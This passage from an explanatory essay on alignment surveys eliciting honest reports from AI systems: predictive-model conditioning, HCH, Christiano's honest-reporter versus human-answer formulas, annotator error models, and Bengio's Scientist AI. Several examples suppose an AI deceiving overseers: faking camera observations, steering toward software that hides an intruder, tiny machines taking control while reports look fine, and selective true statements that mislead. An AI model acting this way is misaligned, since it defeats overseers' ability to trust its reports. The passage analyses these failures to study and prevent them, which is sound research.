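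They found a mild example in a version of GPT-3.5 that wrote an article about the future of AI and attributed it at the end to "an AI writer". They caution that the model's fine-tuning may have biased it towards describing itself as an AI.

The main problem is how unlikely the developers' condition is. Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in a thousand to a malicious AI already existing that can fake any observation. If the requested research had a one-in-a-hundred chance of coming from humans, conditioning on it raises the probability of the malicious AI to about 9%. If the chance was one in a million, the probability rises to 99.9%. Once humans are less likely to produce the research than the malicious AI is to exist, the model will probably predict the AI instead of a human.

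Hubinger and colleagues consider several ways to keep a model from predicting text written by an AI instead of a human. Developers could condition the model on an event that would slow AI development, such as the destruction of chip factories, but that can't rule out an AI that already exists. They could train only on data from before powerful AI was likely, but the model would then lack recent information. Removing all AI-written text from the training data might teach the model never to predict any, but a malicious AI could get people to write text on its behalf.

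They could also split a problem into pieces and ask for each piece in a separate, less ambitious prediction. If each prediction has an independent 1% chance of coming from a malicious AI, developers should expect about one such output in every 100. Feeding one prediction into the next is worse, because a year's worth of research is less likely to appear overnight than after a year. HCH depends on passing answers between copies in this way. Hubinger and colleagues think some such schemes might avoid the problem, but are pessimistic overall about using them with predictive models.

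They therefore accept a limit on what conditioning can safely do. It might achieve whatever a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in, say, five years, but nothing beyond the ability of any conceivable human society. They hope this will be enough to make the next generation of systems safe. This limit is much lower than in Christiano's proposals, where the hypothetical user can keep getting smarter indefinitely.

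### Deliberation that nobody has run

Without training data from the long deliberation, the system in *Safe AI from question-answering* would have to learn from other questions and apply what it learned to the ones that matter, which might not work. Christiano took this as a reason to look for designs that can be trained on the same kind of problem they will face in use.

Data on even short deliberation is hard to collect. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) wanted to use people's quick judgments, which are easier to collect, to help predict their slow ones. They gathered about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people on two tasks. In one, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another without looking anything up, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. They gave a first answer within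 15 seconds, then had another 60 seconds to revise it and another 180 seconds after that. In the other task, people judged whether political statements were true, with longer time limits and access to a search engine.

The slow judgments were significantly more accurate than the fast ones, but by less than the researchers expected, and differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise. Evans and colleagues concluded that the dataset had serious limitations and was unlikely to be a good test of methods for predicting deliberation. The longest stage lasted six minutes and people could finish early, so the results are weak evidence about whether long thought makes people wiser, and the available data are far from "very long deliberation".

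HCH handles the lack of data better, because each step involves only one person and one machine. Developers can replace the ideal version, which they can't observe, with a predictor that estimates what a person would say after consulting that same predictor. *Implementing our considered judgment* describes how to train one. Occasionally, a real person spends a few days on a question with the predictor's help, and the developers add the result to the training data. If the predictor becomes perfect, its answers satisfy the HCH equation.

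Christiano first considered training the predictor on random questions, but almost all random strings are meaningless, so it could get 99.999% of them right and still fail on every question that anyone cares about. He instead proposed having the predictor learn which questions come up during the process, and drawing the training questions from its predictions. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* connects the data collection by Evans and colleagues to this kind of training, in which fast systems learn to predict people who receive increasing amounts of help. Early on, when people get little help, the task is similar to predicting slow judgments.

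Training on each step limits capability. Arbital notes that the trainable versions can't be more capable than the predictor or learning algorithm inside them, and Christiano was unsure whether they would even match it. A person who distrusts surprising answers from the machine is also harder to mislead, but benefits less from its abilities.

Predictive models can train on ordinary text, so they need no special record of deliberation. But developers who want a model to predict a report from the future have no training text from that time. GPT-3.5 seemed to treat text with a future date as if it were written today. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training on documents in chronological order, so that the model always predicts text newer than anything it has seen. This tests whether the model can predict future text, though mostly over short gaps in time.

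### A situation unlike any in the record

The strange environment of the long deliberation might make the user behave erratically. Christiano thinks such a failure would be harmless, but his view depends on the errors being incoherent. The errors could be coherent, though, because a system might predict someone's plan by guessing what the person wants and then planning for that goal itself. A system that plans well but guesses goals badly will output a competent plan for the wrong goal.

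HCH reduces the strangeness because each copy spends only a few days at a computer, but the questions can still seem strange. If a person flips 100,000 coins and the results spell out a sensible question about scientific method, they may reasonably suspect that something odd is going on. Drawing training questions from those the process produces also helps, since the person then sees the same kinds of question in training and in use.

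A predicted person can also come to suspect that they are being simulated. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a company that makes decisions by having a model simulate interviews with a successful chief executive. The simulated executive might notice that the answers are being used to run a company, conclude that the interview is a simulation and change how they respond. The model could prevent the executive from noticing, but this might make the simulation less accurate. Developers can reduce the risk by choosing conditions that are plausible in the real world, but this again limits how much they can ask for.

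### Evidence that stays misleading

More thought doesn't help if the evidence is the same whichever answer is true. In the example of the hacked camera that shows a cat, a person who thinks there is a 1% chance of a hack before watching the footage should still think so afterwards. A thousand years of deliberation can correct a mistake in this reasoning, but neither that nor a million copies of the person with the same footage can move the figure to 99%.

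*Implementing our considered judgment* acknowledges this limit with the example of the exact weight of Mars, which nobody can work out by thought alone. Christiano replied that the AI really needs to know what to do, and that the right thing to do may be to run an experiment. This works for the weight of Mars, and for the camera if someone can go and look in the room. It doesn't help when the person has no reason to suspect a problem, or when an intruder can also fake the result of the check. For predictive models, adding more cameras helps in the same way, as long as nobody can fake them all.

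A better reply gives the hypothetical person everything the AI has. *Safe AI from question-answering* allows the question to include the AI's current internal state, and lets the user deliberate until they understand what the AI is thinking and why. If the AI represents the blackmail of Alice, a user with enough time to decipher that state could find the blackmail there and answer "yes", even if the footage alone would never reveal it. The predicted human would then give the same answer as the honest reporter in the case where their answers originally differed.

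But this makes the prediction much harder, because the AI has to predict what someone would conclude after deciphering its internal state, which no labeller has ever done. If it instead predicts what someone would conclude from the footage alone, it will still match every training answer from labellers who only watched the footage.

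## Reporting what the system itself believes

If an AI already represents the blackmail of Alice, it could report the blackmail directly instead of predicting what someone would conclude after years of deciphering its internal state. A capable system may know things that no labeller can observe, and its users benefit from that knowledge only if it reports its own beliefs.

Evans, in *Truthful and honest AI*, explains how honesty could help with training. An advanced AI's actions may have consequences too complex for people to evaluate, so human feedback can't reliably reward good actions. If the AI is honest, developers can ask it what it expects an action to cause and use the answer in the reward.

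Suppose an AI that runs a building's security proposes new camera software, and predicts that the software will let an intruder replace the video. The guards will see quiet corridors on their screens and say that the building is safe. A human-answer predictor will so say that the software keeps the building safe, and a reward based on its answer encourages the AI to install it. An honest reporter would mention the intruder. Evans suggests, more speculatively, that developers could also ask an honest system how it would behave in hypothetical situations, to find some failures before they happen.

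An honest system, meaning one that asserts only what it believes, can still refuse to answer, so Evans wants systems that are also candid, meaning willing to answer as well as they can. A system that declines to discuss threats against Alice does not help her much, though at least it doesn't assure her friends that she is safe.

### The two targets as formulas

In 2021, Christiano wrote both targets as formulas for a case in which the person and the system have different world models. The person's model is W = (S, P, Ω, O), and the system's is W′ = (S′, P′, Ω, O′). He did not think human thought really works like this, but he expected the same difficulty to arise in more realistic settings.

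| Component | Person's model | System's model |
|---|---|---|
| Possible histories of the world | S, such as rigid objects moving around | S′, such as small parts that join and separate |
| Probability of each history | P | P′ |
| Possible observations, such as videos | Ω | Ω |
| What each history would look like | O | O′ |

P combines expectations about how things start (cars are probably on the road and fish in the ocean) with expectations about how they change (objects mostly obey Newton's laws). The two models share only Ω, because the person and the system can watch the same video even if they describe its contents in different terms.

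Christiano then assumes a function called Answer, which takes a question and a probability distribution over the person's histories and outputs a reply in ordinary language. Asked whether there is a cat in the room, it might output that there was one until recently but it has probably just left. For a question *q* and footage ω, the human-answer predictor computes

$$\text{HumanAnswer}(q,\omega)=\text{Answer}\big(q,\;P(s \mid O(s)=\omega)\big)$$

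The expression inside Answer is what an ideal reasoner with the person's world model would believe after conditioning on the footage.

An honest reporter also needs a translation, *c*, which maps each history in S′ to one in S. For example, *c* might group small parts into objects, or sort plants into the categories people use, so that the system can count the trees in a garden. The honest target is

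$$\text{IntendedAnswer}(q,\omega)=\text{Answer}\big(q,\;c\big(P'(s' \mid O'(s')=\omega)\big)\big)$$

The system first works out, in its own terms, what is probably happening. It then translates each history, keeping its probability, and answers the question from the result. Unlike HumanAnswer, this method needs *c*, which may take many bits to specify, and that affects what a training process is likely to find.

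### A cat and a flicker

Suppose a camera shows a cat, and the footage flickers briefly. Before accounting for the flicker, both models assign a probability of 0.001 to the camera having been hacked. Assume that there is a cat in the room if and only if the camera hasn't been hacked.

In the system's model, the flicker is 20,000 times likelier if someone has hacked the camera. The probability of hacking becomes

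$$\frac{0.001\times 20{,}000}{0.001\times 20{,}000+0.999}=\frac{20}{20.999}\approx 0.952$$

The system's histories might describe a program replacing each frame of the video. The translation *c* maps them to human histories in which someone has tampered with the camera and the room has no cat. IntendedAnswer is therefore that there is a 95% probability of no cat.

In the person's model, the flicker is noise, equally likely with or without hacking, so the probability of hacking stays at 0.001. HumanAnswer is that there is a cat, with a probability of 99.9%.

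The person knows that people can hack cameras, and they update correctly given a model in which flickers carry no information. If they learned that such a flicker was 20,000 times more likely when a camera has been hacked, they would also conclude there was a 95% chance of no cat.

With weaker evidence, the two targets often give the same yes-or-no answer. If the flicker were only 100 times as likely with hacking as without it, the system would put the probability of no cat at about 9%, and both targets would give "yes". The system would favour "no" only if the flicker were more than 999 times as likely with hacking.

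The human-answer predictor ignores the system's belief about hacking even if the system is certain. Christiano describes the predictor as using an indirect translation, which he calls *c*\*:

$$c^*(s')=P\big(s \mid O(s)=O'(s')\big)$$

*c*\* takes a history in the system's model, computes the video it would produce, and returns what someone with the person's model would infer from that video. Suppose the history explicitly records that an intruder has hacked the camera and there is no cat. *c*\* uses only the resulting video, which shows a cat with a flicker, so it still gives a 99.9% probability that there is a cat.

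### What an honest translation leaves out

Even the intended translation loses information. Suppose the system tracks the bacteria in Alice's lungs, while the person's model has no bacteria and treats "sick" as a basic property. After translation, Alice is sick, and her symptoms seem to develop at random. If the person had no concept of sickness either, even the fact that she is coughing would seem random. Christiano thinks real people are more flexible, since they can suspect that something strange is making Alice cough without knowing what it is.

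Losing the bacteria might be harmless, but Christiano also considers an AI whose plan involves building tiny machines that people have no concept of. These machines could easily overpower humans, and computers made from them are steering the future. Since *c* discards the machines, the translated history seems to show people in control, so an honest reporter might answer "yes" to the question "Are we in control?"

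Christiano originally expected this to be a severe problem. He later concluded that it was probably tolerable, though he was not confident. His main reason is that people don't need to understand everything an AI does right away. They need it to keep them safe, leave them free to think, and preserve their options. If they can think well, they will eventually learn about the tiny machines and can then decide what to do about them.

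The machines could still interfere with that thinking, but Christiano argues that any such interference would have effects people can describe. Suppose the machines slightly bias seemingly random events in people's brains so that people eventually choose to make more paperclips. People can understand the claim that these events favour paperclips without knowing what causes the bias. For example, if 100 million events should favour paperclips half the time but do so 50.1% of the time, that is 100,000 more than expected, while the usual variation due to chance is about 5,000. However, someone would have to think of testing for this bias, which is why it matters that the AI answers honestly about it.

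The AI might predict the machines' behaviour for only a few weeks, while the harm takes decades to appear. Christiano replies that if the AI is deliberately causing the harm, or could prevent it, it must be doing some abstract reasoning about the long-term effects. An honest report of that reasoning would be enough, even if it never described the machines. If the computers made of tiny machines do the reasoning instead, the AI must either understand why they will produce harmful actions or simulate their calculations, so it still has something to report.

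Christiano argued that things people can't understand matter only if they have consequences people can understand. He therefore worried more about corrupted observations, such as the hacked camera, than about alien concepts. His argument does not cover harm that the AI fails to foresee, but no report of the AI's beliefs could reveal that harm. It also assumes that people otherwise have AI systems as capable as the one causing the trouble.

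A system could also warn the user when a translation loses something important. One critic, writing from the perspective of formal logic, imagines someone guarding their jade in a vault in 1763, a century before anyone discovered that "jade" referred to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. An AI predicts that a procedure will turn the jadeite in the vault into nephrite. If the owner asks whether the jade will still be there, "yes" is correct in the language of 1763. But the owner may care about a property that only jadeite has, so the critic would like the AI to add that its answer leaves out details beyond the owner's understanding. Similarly, if Alice has a few unusual bacteria in her lungs that will not make her ill, Christiano would rather the system explain this than just call her "sick" or "not sick".

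Such warnings have limited value. As the AI learns more that people don't understand, it will attach warnings to more of its answers, and users will have to trust it anyway or restrict it to actions they understand. Letting the AI update the meanings of words itself would be worse. The critic imagines people who call both moonshine and H₂O "water". A thief swaps their bottle of moonshine for a bottle of H₂O, and they ask the AI whether the bottle of water is still in the vault. An AI that has updated "water" to mean only H₂O says "yes", which is true by its definition but misleads the owners.

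### Whether every real answer is a human answer

The formulas assume that there is an intended translation. A commenter on Christiano's 2021 proposal for training honest systems questioned whether the training had any honest target. The proposal contrasted the "real answer" with the answer a human would give, but offered no way to tell real answers from fake ones. The commenter argued that an answer can only be more or less useful for some purpose, and that because people choose the purpose, any "real" answer is ultimately a human one. On this view, a system trained toward either target learns to imitate people, and the targets differ only in how direct the imitation is.

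Christiano replied with the example of the data centre where an intruder tampered with the logs. He calls "no one entered" a wrong answer on practical grounds, because such answers appear at critical points in stories about how an AI causes a catastrophe. He therefore looks for what produced them. One possible cause is that the model imitates people who have seen only the altered logs, and developers can look for an algorithm that avoids this.

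He regards only two things as fundamental: algorithms that people can run, and stories about how those algorithms could lead to bad outcomes. Concepts such as honesty help people find those stories, and people can make them more precise as they work through examples. He compares this to mathematics, where people first agree on what counts as a valid proof and then develop shared intuitions by seeing which ones help them prove things.

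The commenter replied with the case of the authorised technician. They accepted that Christiano's distinction could identify some obviously wrong answers, but thought ordinary language was too ambiguous for the distinction to solve alignment by itself. Another participant suggested that much of the disagreement came from the word "honestly", and that Christiano could have asked for appropriate answers to the best of the system's knowledge. This participant did not think his proposal required the world to have one true set of categories.

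The objection is partly right. In Christiano's formulas, S and Answer belong to the person's side of the formalism, so people determine what "cat" and "no one" mean, but not whether someone has hacked the camera. In the flicker example, both targets use the same meaning of "cat" but give different answers because their models treat the flicker differently. Even if a real answer is just a useful one, the system's answer would be more useful to someone looking for the cat.

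The technician example instead concerns what the question means. Both formulas contain Answer, which determines whether "no one" includes authorised staff. Predicting a human's answer doesn't remove the ambiguity either, since the person also has to interpret the question.

### Choosing which true thing to say

Another commenter on *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* pointed out that a question usually has many honest answers. Suppose someone asks what is happening in the room with the hacked camera. The system could truthfully say that there are four chairs, that the heating is on, or that an intruder has replaced the video. To choose among these, the system needs some idea of what the person wants to know.

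The commenter divided answering into deciding what is true and then deciding which true thing to say. The second step depends on human values, so a system that did it well would seem to need something close to a prediction of the human's answer. The commenter was therefore unsure when developers would want the honest answer to differ from the predicted one. Some cases are clear, but a general rule is harder to state. For example, nobody trusts a labeller who is being blackmailed, but it is less clear whether to trust one who is afraid, mildly anxious or unusually optimistic.

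Christiano replied that developers should compare two answers and penalise one only if it is much more wrong than the other, rather than train the system to reproduce one particular answer. The system would then not be penalised for mentioning the chairs when the other answer mentions the heating, but it could be penalised for giving the wrong answer about whether there is a cat.

Christiano would deal with relevance separately, after finding a way to get honest answers to closed questions such as "Has someone hacked the camera?". For an open question, two AI debaters could argue over which answer is better, and a judge could use the honest system to check their factual claims. If one debater recommends telling the user about the chairs, the other can point out that the user would much rather know about the intruder. The judge can then ask the honest system whether there is an intruder.

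Hubinger was more optimistic that training on closed questions would be enough. Developers could train a system on questions to which the honest answer and the predicted human answer are the same, then ask it open questions. This would work if the system had learned to answer honestly, but he acknowledged that it would be hard to know whether it had.

Neither reply satisfied the commenter. Physical laws constrain facts so tightly that a system can learn a good model of the world from limited data, but it isn't clear that preferences have a similar structure. So a system might learn to count chairs correctly and still be bad at deciding whether anyone cared about them. The commenter first suggested that training on closed questions could not teach a system what to say, then weakened the claim to say that it might not.

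Using a debate also creates a second version of the original problem. "Which answer is better, Alice's or Bob's?" is a closed question, but a judge model can answer it by saying which one it believes is better or by predicting which one a human judge would prefer. The two can differ if the human judge has been misled. Christiano agreed that problems like this would need a lot of work, but thought other problems were more likely to make the approach fail and should be worked on first.

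A system can model the person asking without copying that person's beliefs. A doctor has to predict whether a patient would rather hear about side effects or the cost of treatment, but does not base the diagnosis on what the patient believes. Likewise, a system could use its model of the user to choose a closed question and its model of the world to answer it. A user who cares whether there is a cat would learn that there probably isn't one, even though they would have predicted that there was.

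The system could still give the user a false impression by choosing which true statements to make. It could describe the chairs and the heating in detail and never mention the intruder. The user could find out by asking whether someone has hacked the camera, but may have no reason to ask. Candour about what matters is therefore harder to specify than honesty about a particular closed question.

### Translations that make the labels true

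The critic who raised the example of jade has another objection, which applies even to closed questions. In logic, whether a sentence is true depends on an interpretation, which connects the words of a language to objects and properties in some domain. If "diamond" refers to eggs, then "the diamond is in the carton" can be true in a kitchen with no diamonds.

Developers who train an honest reporter look for an interpretation of the system's internal state. If they accept any interpretation that makes the labellers' answers true, there may be many. For example, the system might have one internal variable for a cat in the room and another for a cat on the screen.

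| Footage | Cat in the room | Cat on the screen | Labeller: "Is there a cat?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tuesday | No | No | No |
| Wednesday, with a hacked camera | No | Yes | Yes |

If "cat" refers to the variable for a cat on the screen, every label is true. With this translation, the developers have made the system honest by changing what its words mean. The reporter never misreports the variable, but on Wednesday it still tells users that there is a cat.

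More labels can eliminate accidental matches. If a system had a million irrelevant yes-or-no variables that behaved like independent coin flips, about 1,000 would match all ten of a set of ten labels by chance. With 40 labels, the chance that any of them would match all 40 is about one in a million. But the variable for a cat on the screen will keep matching, because it tracks what the labellers see.

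A more extreme reporter could predict the labeller's answer and then construct an interpretation under which that answer is true. The critic supports this possibility with Gödel's completeness theorem, by which every consistent set of first-order sentences is true under some interpretation. The logician can choose the domain, however, whereas a trained system has a particular internal state, so the theorem doesn't prove that every system allows such an interpretation. The critic claims only that one is more likely to exist as the system grows relative to the number of labels.

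Christiano's formalism excludes translations invented separately for each question. The map *c* takes a history of the world and does not depend on the question, so "cat" can't refer to different variables in different questions. But *c*\* is also a fixed map that does not depend on the question, so this restriction does not exclude the human-answer predictor.

Philosophers have long asked what makes one interpretation of a language correct. *ELK Thought Dump* describes the radical interpreter, a hypothetical being who has all the information needed to determine what a language means but doesn't yet understand it. In the cat example, the interpreter could look into the room on Wednesday and see which variable followed the cat. Developers generally can't check the physical facts this way, so they might be unable to find the correct translation even if the facts determine one.

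The critic suggests looking at a variable's history. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because people gave the planet that name in 1846 and later speakers learned it from them. Similarly, developers could watch a network as it learns and record what a variable responded to when it first formed. The critic also proposes training reporters on the work of experts who study what the parts of a network represent. A reporter trained this way would at least have to use the network's structure, though it would copy any systematic errors the experts made. This approach would also require a much better understanding of networks than researchers had when the critic proposed it.

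Christiano considered a test based on how translations handle changes. Suppose someone turns the hacked camera to face a wall, but the fake video continues to show a cat. The developers can turn the camera in the system's model and then translate the result, or translate first and turn the camera in the person's model. With the right translation, the order shouldn't matter:

$$c\big(f'(t,s')\big)=f\big(t,c(s')\big)$$

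Here *t* is the change, *f*′ applies it in the system's model, and *f* applies it in the person's model. With the intended translation, translating before or after the change gives a hacked camera facing a wall. With *c*\*, translating first gives a real cat, which is out of view once the camera turns. Turning the camera first leaves the video unchanged, so *c*\* translates the result as a camera still pointing at a cat. The two results disagree, so *c*\* fails the test.

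Christiano liked this idea but couldn't make it work. To use the test, developers must know which change in the system's internal state corresponds to turning the camera. He saw no good way to learn this except by transferring the change from the person's model through *c*\*, which would defeat the purpose of the test.

The critic still wants an honest reporter, one that gives the system's beliefs under the intended interpretation, whether or not those beliefs are correct. They object to treating agreement with the labels as evidence that developers have found that interpretation.

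### Finding out what a system believes by asking it

It may also be unclear whether a system has one set of beliefs to translate. Evans asks whether GPT-3 knows that the answer to a question is "yes" if it can accurately predict that a scientist would say "yes" and a layperson would say "no". The probability a language model gives to the words "Next week it will rain" also differs from the probability it gives to rain next week. The words may be unlikely because people usually phrase forecasts differently.

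Christiano has assigned beliefs to a question-answering system by simply asking it. On this approach, if the system says there are "probably" infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13), then it believes there probably are. He does not intend this as a general definition of belief. It would not work for someone who spoke a different language or answered dishonestly. It also can't by itself distinguish a system that reports its own beliefs from one that predicts human answers, because a predictor that says there is a cat would count as believing there is one.

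The method becomes useful when Christiano compares a system's stated beliefs with those of another computation, such as the one that predicts what will happen in the room. He considers every reasonable way of assigning beliefs to that computation. For example, one could interpret a chess program as trying to win and infer what it believes about the rules, or as trying to play like a human and infer what it believes about people. Christiano requires the question-answering system to be better informed than the computation under all of these interpretations, so he does not need to decide which one is correct.

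The system is better informed than the reporter, roughly, if a judge who learned both sets of beliefs would trust the system's. In the flicker example, one reasonable interpretation of the internal calculation is that it gives a 95% probability to there being no cat. A reporter that says there is almost certainly a cat fails if the judge would trust the calculation instead. A strange interpretation that gives the calculation absurd beliefs does not make the reporter fail, because the judge would not trust those beliefs over the reporter's.

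The interpretation must not supply the knowledge. Otherwise someone could credit a pocket calculator with knowing the cure for a disease by inventing a code in which its display spells out the cure. Christiano excludes such cases by requiring that the interpretation not do "the hard work", but he relies on examples to explain this requirement and calls it the biggest source of informality in the definition. A commenter objected that inferring beliefs from outputs has the same problem as inferring preferences from behaviour, since the observer's assumptions determine the result. Considering many interpretations makes the test less dependent on any one assumption, but someone still has to decide which interpretations are reasonable.

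The result also depends on the judge. If the judge knows a fact that the system doesn't, the system fails, since the judge can't trust it on everything. A company's engineers might therefore conclude that their system is well informed while a user with different beliefs disagrees. Christiano regarded this definition as preliminary. He hoped a better one would not depend on the judge, but thought it would probably require an account of justified belief. He believed philosophers had not made enough progress on that problem.

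## Treating the truth as a hidden cause of human answers

A labeller who says there is a cat in the room usually says so partly because there is one, but their eyesight, their attention and the camera also affect the answer. A system could therefore treat whether there is a cat as a hidden variable, use human answers as noisy evidence about it, and output a probability that the cat is there. This third target differs from both what the person would answer and what the system's internal state represents. Arbital's strawberry example pointed towards this approach, and statisticians have had a method for simple cases since the 1970s.

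### Grading annotators without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered patient records, which often contain mistakes. They showed how to estimate each observer's error rates even when nobody knows the patient's true response. In their model, each item has a hidden true label, and each annotator *w* gives answer *k* with probability *e*ᵤ(*k* | *c*) when the true label is *c*. Once the true label is fixed, the annotators' errors are independent. If *p*(*c*) is how common label *c* is, the probability of the answers *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ to one item is

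$$P(y_1,\dots,y_m)=\sum_c p(c)\prod_{w=1}^{m} e_w(y_w \mid c)$$

The algorithm starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote. It estimates each annotator's error rates from the current guess, then uses those rates to calculate new probabilities for the true labels. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

This works because agreement between annotators carries information about their accuracy. Suppose three people label thousands of videos, half of which show a cat, and each person is equally accurate with and without a cat. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂ and they agree at rate *r*₁₂, then

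$$2r_{12}-1=(2a_1-1)(2a_2-1)$$

Each pair of annotators gives one such equation, so three people give three equations for three unknown accuracies. If Ann and Bob agree on 74% of the videos, Ann and Cy on 66%, and Bob and Cy on 62%, then Ann is right 90% of the time, Bob 80% and Cy 70%. These estimates can correct a majority vote. If only Ann sees a cat, the majority says "no", but the odds that there is a cat are almost even, because Ann's answer counts for about as much as the other two combined.

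The equations have another solution that fits all the answers equally well, in which Ann is right 10% of the time, Bob 20% and Cy 30%, and every true label is reversed. To rule it out, the developers have to assume that people are right more often than wrong, or check a few videos themselves. A single checked video on which all three were right favours the sensible solution by 84 to 1.

Averaging also explains how an imitator can outperform the people it imitates. In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) points out that people's answers to a question vary, so a model that always gives the average answer has a smaller error than the average person. But averaging doesn't remove a mistake that everyone makes, and Cunningham notes that a model trained this way will answer questions about astrology like an astrologer.

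### Thirty people watching the same faked feed

Suppose three independent annotators are each right 80% of the time, the odds of a cat start out even, and all three say "yes". Each "yes" is four times as likely if there is a cat (0.8) as if there isn't (0.2), so the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1.

Now add a 10% chance that all three watched the same faked feed of a cat and would say "yes" whatever was in the room. The odds fall to about 5 to 1:

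$$\frac{0.9\times 0.8^3+0.1}{0.9\times 0.2^3+0.1}=\frac{0.5608}{0.1072}\approx 5.2$$

More annotators eventually make things worse.

| Annotators, all saying "yes" | Odds of a cat if errors are independent | Odds with a 10% chance of a faked feed | Probability that the feed is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 | 18% |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 5.2 to 1 | 30% |
| 10 | About a million to 1 | 2.0 to 1 | 67% |
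| 30 | About 10^18 to 1 | 1.01 to 1 | 99.4% |

Thirty people who are each wrong a fifth of the time would all correctly say "yes" only about once in 800 cases. When all thirty do say "yes", the most likely explanation is a faked feed, which carries no information about the room.

This assumes that an intruder is equally likely to fake the feed whether or not there is a cat. Suppose instead that intruders fake it only to hide that the cat is missing, and do so in 10% of the cases where it is. If three annotators all say there is a cat, the odds are still about 5 to 1 that they are right. If thirty all say so, the odds are about 81 to 1 that the cat is gone.

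A model that wrongly assumes independent errors also overrates the annotators. Suppose one video in ten is fake and shows a cat or an empty room at random, while three people are right about 80% of the real videos. Their true accuracy over all the videos is 77%, but each pair agrees 71% of the time. Because their shared mistakes raise the agreement rate, the equations above give each person an accuracy of 83%. With only three annotators, the wrong model fits the answers perfectly, so the data contain no sign of the problem.

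With more annotators, the developers would notice more unanimous answers than independent errors would explain, and they could add a hidden variable for a shared cause of error. But easy questions produce unanimous answers too, and the answers alone can't distinguish a clear video from a convincing fake. To tell them apart, someone has to inspect the camera or look in the room. The model can therefore correct for independent errors, but it can correct for shared errors only if it includes their cause. Even then, it may only learn to be unsure. If every annotator missed the blackmail of Alice for the same reason, hiring more of them would not reveal it.

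### "Someone wrote X" and "X is true"

Dawid and Skene's model has one hidden label per item and one set of error rates per annotator. A much richer model could include hacked cameras, rumours and reasons to lie. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They care less about whether someone would say X than about whether X is true. The presence of the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" in the training data shows only that someone wrote it. Instructing a language model to make only true statements doesn't solve the problem, because people given that instruction still lie and make mistakes, and a model that predicts their text will do the same.

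Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what, written as statements in natural or formal language. An inference machine answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions. Each theory's weight is its prior multiplied by the probability it gives to the data. The prior favours short theories, as in the earlier definition of a person from recorded examples. That definition output the person's next answer, whereas Scientist AI outputs the probability of a statement inside the theories, such as "there is a cat in the room".

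In the case of the three annotators, theories in which the feed is faked have a combined weight of 0.30 and give a 50% chance of a cat. Theories in which the feed is genuine have a combined weight of 0.70 and give a 98.5% chance. The weighted average is 84%, or odds of about 5 to 1, as before.

The follow-up paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes how the training data should distinguish claims from facts. Before training, a pipeline converts every source into one of two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a completed computation, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, with the date and place of publication. Most text becomes communication acts, which can be true even when the claims they record are false. For example, one might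 state that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward.

Training then has to connect the record to the claim. A component called the Explainer proposes hidden statements that could account for a record. Whenever someone has claimed X, these must include "X is true". A neural network called the Predictor assigns each hidden statement a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities according to how well the statements explain the data. This trains the Predictor on plain factual statements even in fields where nearly all the data are people's claims. A user can later ask for the probability of "there is a cat in the room" instead of "a guard would say there is a cat in the room". Bengio and colleagues would train the Predictor from scratch instead of starting with an existing language model.

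Cunningham had described a simpler way to get something other than the human answer, which is to have the model complete a report instead of answering a question. Suppose a model trained on astronomical records has picked up a pattern that no astronomer knows. If asked "where will Venus be on June the 16th?", it should give the astronomers' answer. If asked to continue "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it should use the pattern and give a more accurate answer. Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model beating people this way. A person also still writes the report, so if the telescope were faulty, the model would reproduce its faulty reading.

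### Whether the hidden variable means what it says

A variable named "X is true" might come to represent something else, such as "people generally believe X". The name alone can't prevent this, so it matters what the training rewards.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) presents a small mathematical model in which a truth variable helps with prediction. Each text makes two claims, and a hidden bit determines whether both are true or both are picked at random from a list of possible claims. If the two cases are equally common and the list has ten entries, a predictor that ignores the bit gives the true second claim a probability of 55%. A predictor that infers the bit from the first claim predicts the text better, because it raises this probability to 92% after a true first claim and lowers it to 10% after a false one.

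Knowing the truth helps a model predict the text here because the false claims are random and independent of each other. If the unreliable texts all repeated the same falsehood, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, the falsehood would be just as predictable as the truth. A model could then predict the text well by learning which claim each author makes, without representing which claim is true.

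Bengio and colleagues argue that the learned variables will still tend to represent facts, because facts usually cause beliefs, and one fact can explain what many sources say. If a chemical compound has some property, that explains claims about it in different journals and languages, which would otherwise need separate explanations. A variable with the wrong meaning might match some records, but it would generally fail to fit all the related measurements, translations, contradictions and deductions. Bengio and colleagues present this as an assumption to test in a real system. For example, developers could ask about the same claim in factual and "someone said" forms, and check that the answers differ when they should.

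The argument is fairly convincing for broken mirrors. If they brought seven years of bad luck, this would show up in accident and hospital records that don't depend on what people believe about mirrors. The argument is weaker for the cat. If every record of the room comes from the hacked camera, the belief that there is a cat explains the records as well as a real cat does. A system that considers hacking can use evidence about other cameras to estimate how common hacking is, but it may still end up near even odds on whether the cat is real.

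The pipeline can also introduce errors. Suppose a wind gauge has jammed at zero, as in the example from Friedl and colleagues. If the pipeline records "the gauge read zero", a theory in which the gauge is jammed can explain the record. If it records "there was no wind" as a factual observation, conditioning gives that statement a probability of one, and no later evidence can lower it. Bengio and colleagues accept that such errors will sometimes occur and recommend checks on data quality. They specify what the pipeline must do but do not provide an algorithm for it. Until one exists, it is hard to know how often claims would be mistakenly recorded as facts.

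### What Scientist AI is supposed to guarantee

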